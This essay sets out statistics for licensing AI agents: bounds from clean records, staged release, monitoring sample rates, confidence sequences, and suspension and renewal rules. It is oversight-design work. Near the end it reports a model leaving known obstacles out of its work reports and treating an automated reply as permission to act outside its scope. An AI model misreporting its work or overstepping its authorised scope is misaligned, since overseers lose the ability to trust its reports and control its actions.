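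In the simplest case, the assessor has some prior belief π that the system never fails. If it does fail sometimes, its failure probability q could be anything above zero. After N clean actions, the chance that the next m are also clean is

$$\frac{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-q)^{N+m}}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-q)^{N}}$$

CBI uses the q that minimises this. For example, with a prior belief of 50 percent and 1,000 clean actions, we can ask about the next 100.

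| Failure rate if the system is faulty | Chance it passed the first 1,000 | Chance the system is faulty, given the record | Chance a faulty system fails in the next 100 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.12% | 30.1% | 23.1% | 11.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 39.4% | 0.3% |

The most dangerous failure rate is about one in 820 actions. A system with a much higher rate would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a much lower rate will probably get through another 100 actions. The worst-case chance that the next 100 actions are clean is therefore 97.4 percent. Salako and Muhammad's general solution for clean records gives the same figure.

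The result depends on the 50 percent belief. If the assessor states no belief, the worst-case chance is zero, because the critic may assume that q is close to 1, however unlikely that makes the record. A belief of 10 percent gives a worst-case chance of 90 percent. The uniform prior gives a chance of 90.9 percent.

An assessor who can't defend a belief in perfection could instead claim to be 50 percent sure that the agent fails on at most one action in 10,000. The worst-case chance of no failure in the next 100 actions is then 96.4 percent. Which of the two beliefs the assessor can support matters little over a stage this short but a great deal over a long one, because even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 actions will fail eventually. The assessor should not be close to certain of either belief. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, note that the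 first Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, despite expensive development and checking.

They also calculate how much further use a clean record supports, depending on the strength of the belief that the system is fault-free. For a 95 percent chance of no failure, a 10 percent belief supports further use equal to only a twenty-fifth of the record, a 50 percent belief supports a fifth, and a 92 percent belief supports five times the record.

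With the 50 percent belief, 1,000 clean actions justify 200 more. If those are also clean, the 1,200 justify another 240, and after 13 stages the total passes 10,000. Each stage carries a risk of failure of up to 5 percent. After the first 1,000 actions, the risk of at least one failure over all 13 stages could be as high as about 40 percent. A body that would not accept that risk for the whole expansion should not approve it just because each stage looks safe.

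A stage should also have its limit in actions, not in days. Bishop and colleagues work out what happens when a fleet of vehicles grows at a constant rate. The total distance driven after time t is proportional to t². If past use supports k times as much again, the horizon h in calendar time satisfies

$$(t+h)^2=(k+1)\,t^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

With k = 5, a year of safe driving supports about 1.45 more years for a growing fleet, compared with five for a fleet of fixed size. If the maker doubles production after five years, the growing fleet's horizon drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8. The number of copies of a software agent can grow much faster. An agent with 1,000 clean actions and a horizon of 200 actions will reach that horizon in one day at 200 actions a day. If the operator starts ten copies, they will reach it in less than two and a half hours.

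A failure ends this form of staged release because it proves that the system is not fault-free, so the assessor can no longer hold the belief on which the calculation was based. A new version also ends it, unless the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse. OpenAI follows a similar pattern without these formulas. It now requires its Astra-based models to pass alignment evaluations and then a period of restricted use before it makes them more widely available to its own staff as coding agents.

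### How soon monitoring finds a failure

Once the agent acts alone, only checks can reveal that its failure rate has risen. Suppose a perfect oracle checks a randomly chosen share a of the actions. An action is both a failure and checked with probability aq, so the first failure comes to light after

$$\frac{1}{a\,q}$$

actions on average. If the oracle checks 10 percent of actions and the agent fails on 1 percent, that is 1,000 actions, or five days at 200 a day. About ten failures have occurred by then, including the one that the oracle found. With bad luck it takes much longer, and there is a 5 percent chance that nobody finds a failure in the first 2,995 actions, by which time there have been about 30.

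The average number of failures up to the first discovery is 1/a, whatever the value of q. A worse agent fails more often, but the checks catch it sooner, and the two effects cancel. This makes it easy to choose what share of actions to check. If each failure wastes $400 of computing, checking 10 percent of actions means an average loss of $4,000 before the first discovery, and checking 1 percent means $40,000.

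If an oracle detects only a share s of the failures it examines, the average rises to 1/(as), or about 17 failures if a is 10 percent and s is 60 percent. Delays in review allow more failures. If reviewers look at each month's sample at the end of the month, as they may in the last phase of the Utah pilot, an agent that makes two bad edits a day can make 60 before the review begins.

Automatic monitors can examine everything. OpenAI runs one on all of Astra's work with tools, inside and outside the company, so a is 100 percent and the result depends entirely on s. Replacing the model can lower s as well as raise q. In tests where nobody had asked the models to hide anything, monitors that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions generally judged its behaviour less accurately than Sol's. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that a later version was more likely to leave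 out known obstacles when reporting its work. A reviewer who relies on such reports would notice fewer failures after the change and might mistake this for an improvement. The body should therefore measure s again each time the model changes, for example with planted errors.

### Bounds that allow checking at any time

People want to act on each monitoring result as soon as it arrives, but the zero-failure bound doesn't allow this because it requires a test plan fixed in advance. Stopping early is still attractive because it saves money. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test of a language model once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

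An assessor can use a running score to build a bound that remains valid however often the results are checked. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5 percent and the developer expects the agent to fail about 1 percent of the time. The score starts at 1. After each clean action, the assessor multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is how much more likely a clean action is from an agent with a 1 percent failure rate than from one with a 5 percent rate. After each failure, the assessor multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The agent gets its licence if the score ever reaches 20.

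For an agent that fails exactly 5 percent of the time, the average multiplier is

$$0.95\times\frac{0.99}{0.95}+0.05\times\frac{0.01}{0.05}=1$$

so its score doesn't grow on average, and a worse agent's score tends to shrink. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity of this kind, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. An agent at or above the tolerance therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of getting the licence, even if the test never ends and the assessor looks after every action.

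This freedom makes the test a little longer. An agent that never fails needs 73 actions to pass, compared with 59 under the fixed plan, and each failure adds about 39. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent passes after about 120 actions on average. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of ever passing, whereas under the restart rule it would always pass eventually.

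An assessor can keep such a score for every possible value of q, and discard each value whose score reaches 20. The values that remain at each moment form a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct together with 95 percent probability. If the assessor has no particular rate in mind and averages the score over all of them, the upper bound after N clean trials is the q that satisfies

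$$(N+1)(1-q)^N=\alpha$$

After 299 clean trials, this bound is 2.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary bound. After 2,995, it is 0.37 percent, compared with 0.1 percent. A developer who states an expected failure rate beforehand gets a tighter bound if the guess is good.

### Rules for suspending a licence

A confidence sequence assumes that q stays the same, but a body that monitors an agent mainly wants to know whether q has changed. A long good record can delay the detection of a change. Suppose an agent has passed 3,000 checks without a failure and then starts to fail on 5 percent of its actions. If the body keeps adding to the same record and applies the ordinary bound, the bound takes about 500 more checks to rise above 1 percent. With one action in ten checked, the agent makes about 250 bad edits by then. Rules for suspension should therefore depend on recent checks.

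The next table compares three rules for agents with a tolerance of 1 percent. Each agent makes 200 edits a day, of which a perfect oracle checks 20, and its failure rate is constant from the first day.

| The body suspends the licence when | Average time for an agent failing 0.1% of the time | 1% | 5% | Bad edits by the 5% agent before suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check finds any failure | 50 days | 5 days | 1 day | 10 |
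| A check finds a failure within 100 checks of the last one found | 575 days | 13 days | 2 days | 20 |
| A review every 30 days finds two or more failures | 246 days | 31 days | 30 days | 300 |

Suspending an agent after any failure stops a bad agent soonest, but it also stops an agent with a tenth of the tolerated failure rate about every seven weeks. Suspending only when a second failure soon follows the first doubles the number of bad edits from 10 to 20, but lets the good agent work more than ten times as long. The monthly review allows more bad edits than this second rule and stops the good agent sooner. Its only advantage is convenience, which matters little because a program can easily count the checks.

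The choice also depends on how much harm a failure does. If users can easily reverse an edit, ten more bad edits are worth accepting for fewer interruptions. Where one failure is serious, the body should suspend the licence at once and investigate, even though most suspensions of a good agent will prove unnecessary. Suspension need not be very disruptive, since the agent can keep working with a human approving each action while it collects trials for a new test. The body should still count the agent's earlier failures and attempts under the rules it set beforehand.

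### Renewal

A licence that runs for a fixed term forces the developer to keep producing evidence. The body can require that the checks made during the term support the tolerance on their own, without help from the original record. If the agent acts M times during the term, the body checks aM actions and needs about 3/ε of them to be clean, so

$$a \ge \frac{3}{\varepsilon M}$$

εM is the average number of failures during the term for an agent whose failure rate equals the tolerance. For 6,000 edits in 30 days, a tolerance of 1 percent allows 60 failures, and checking 5 percent of the edits is enough. A tolerance of 0.1 percent allows six, and reviewers would have to check half of all edits, which saves little of the work the licence was meant to remove. If the tolerance allows fewer than three failures in the term, even checking every action cannot support renewal.

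A licensing body can lengthen the term, but an agent that has become worse may then keep operating for longer. It is probably better to combine a long renewal period with a rule that can suspend the licence on any day. The long period gives the body time to collect enough evidence to show that a low failure rate still holds, and the daily rule, which needs far fewer checks, catches a large deterioration. Both will miss a slow rise in the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent for some time.

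Some changes, such as a new model, an edited prompt or an additional tool, should end the licence even if the system has not failed. If the previous version is still available, the operator can keep using it under its existing licence while running trials on the replacement. Developers sometimes have to keep an older version in use for other reasons. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, its head of safety systems told reporters. Users kept the version they had.

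The licensing body needs a way to enforce a suspension. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before acting outside its scope and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So an instruction to ask first is a weak safeguard if nobody is there to answer. The operator should withdraw the agent's credentials for the suspended class of actions, so that any it attempts without human approval will fail, whatever the agent concludes.
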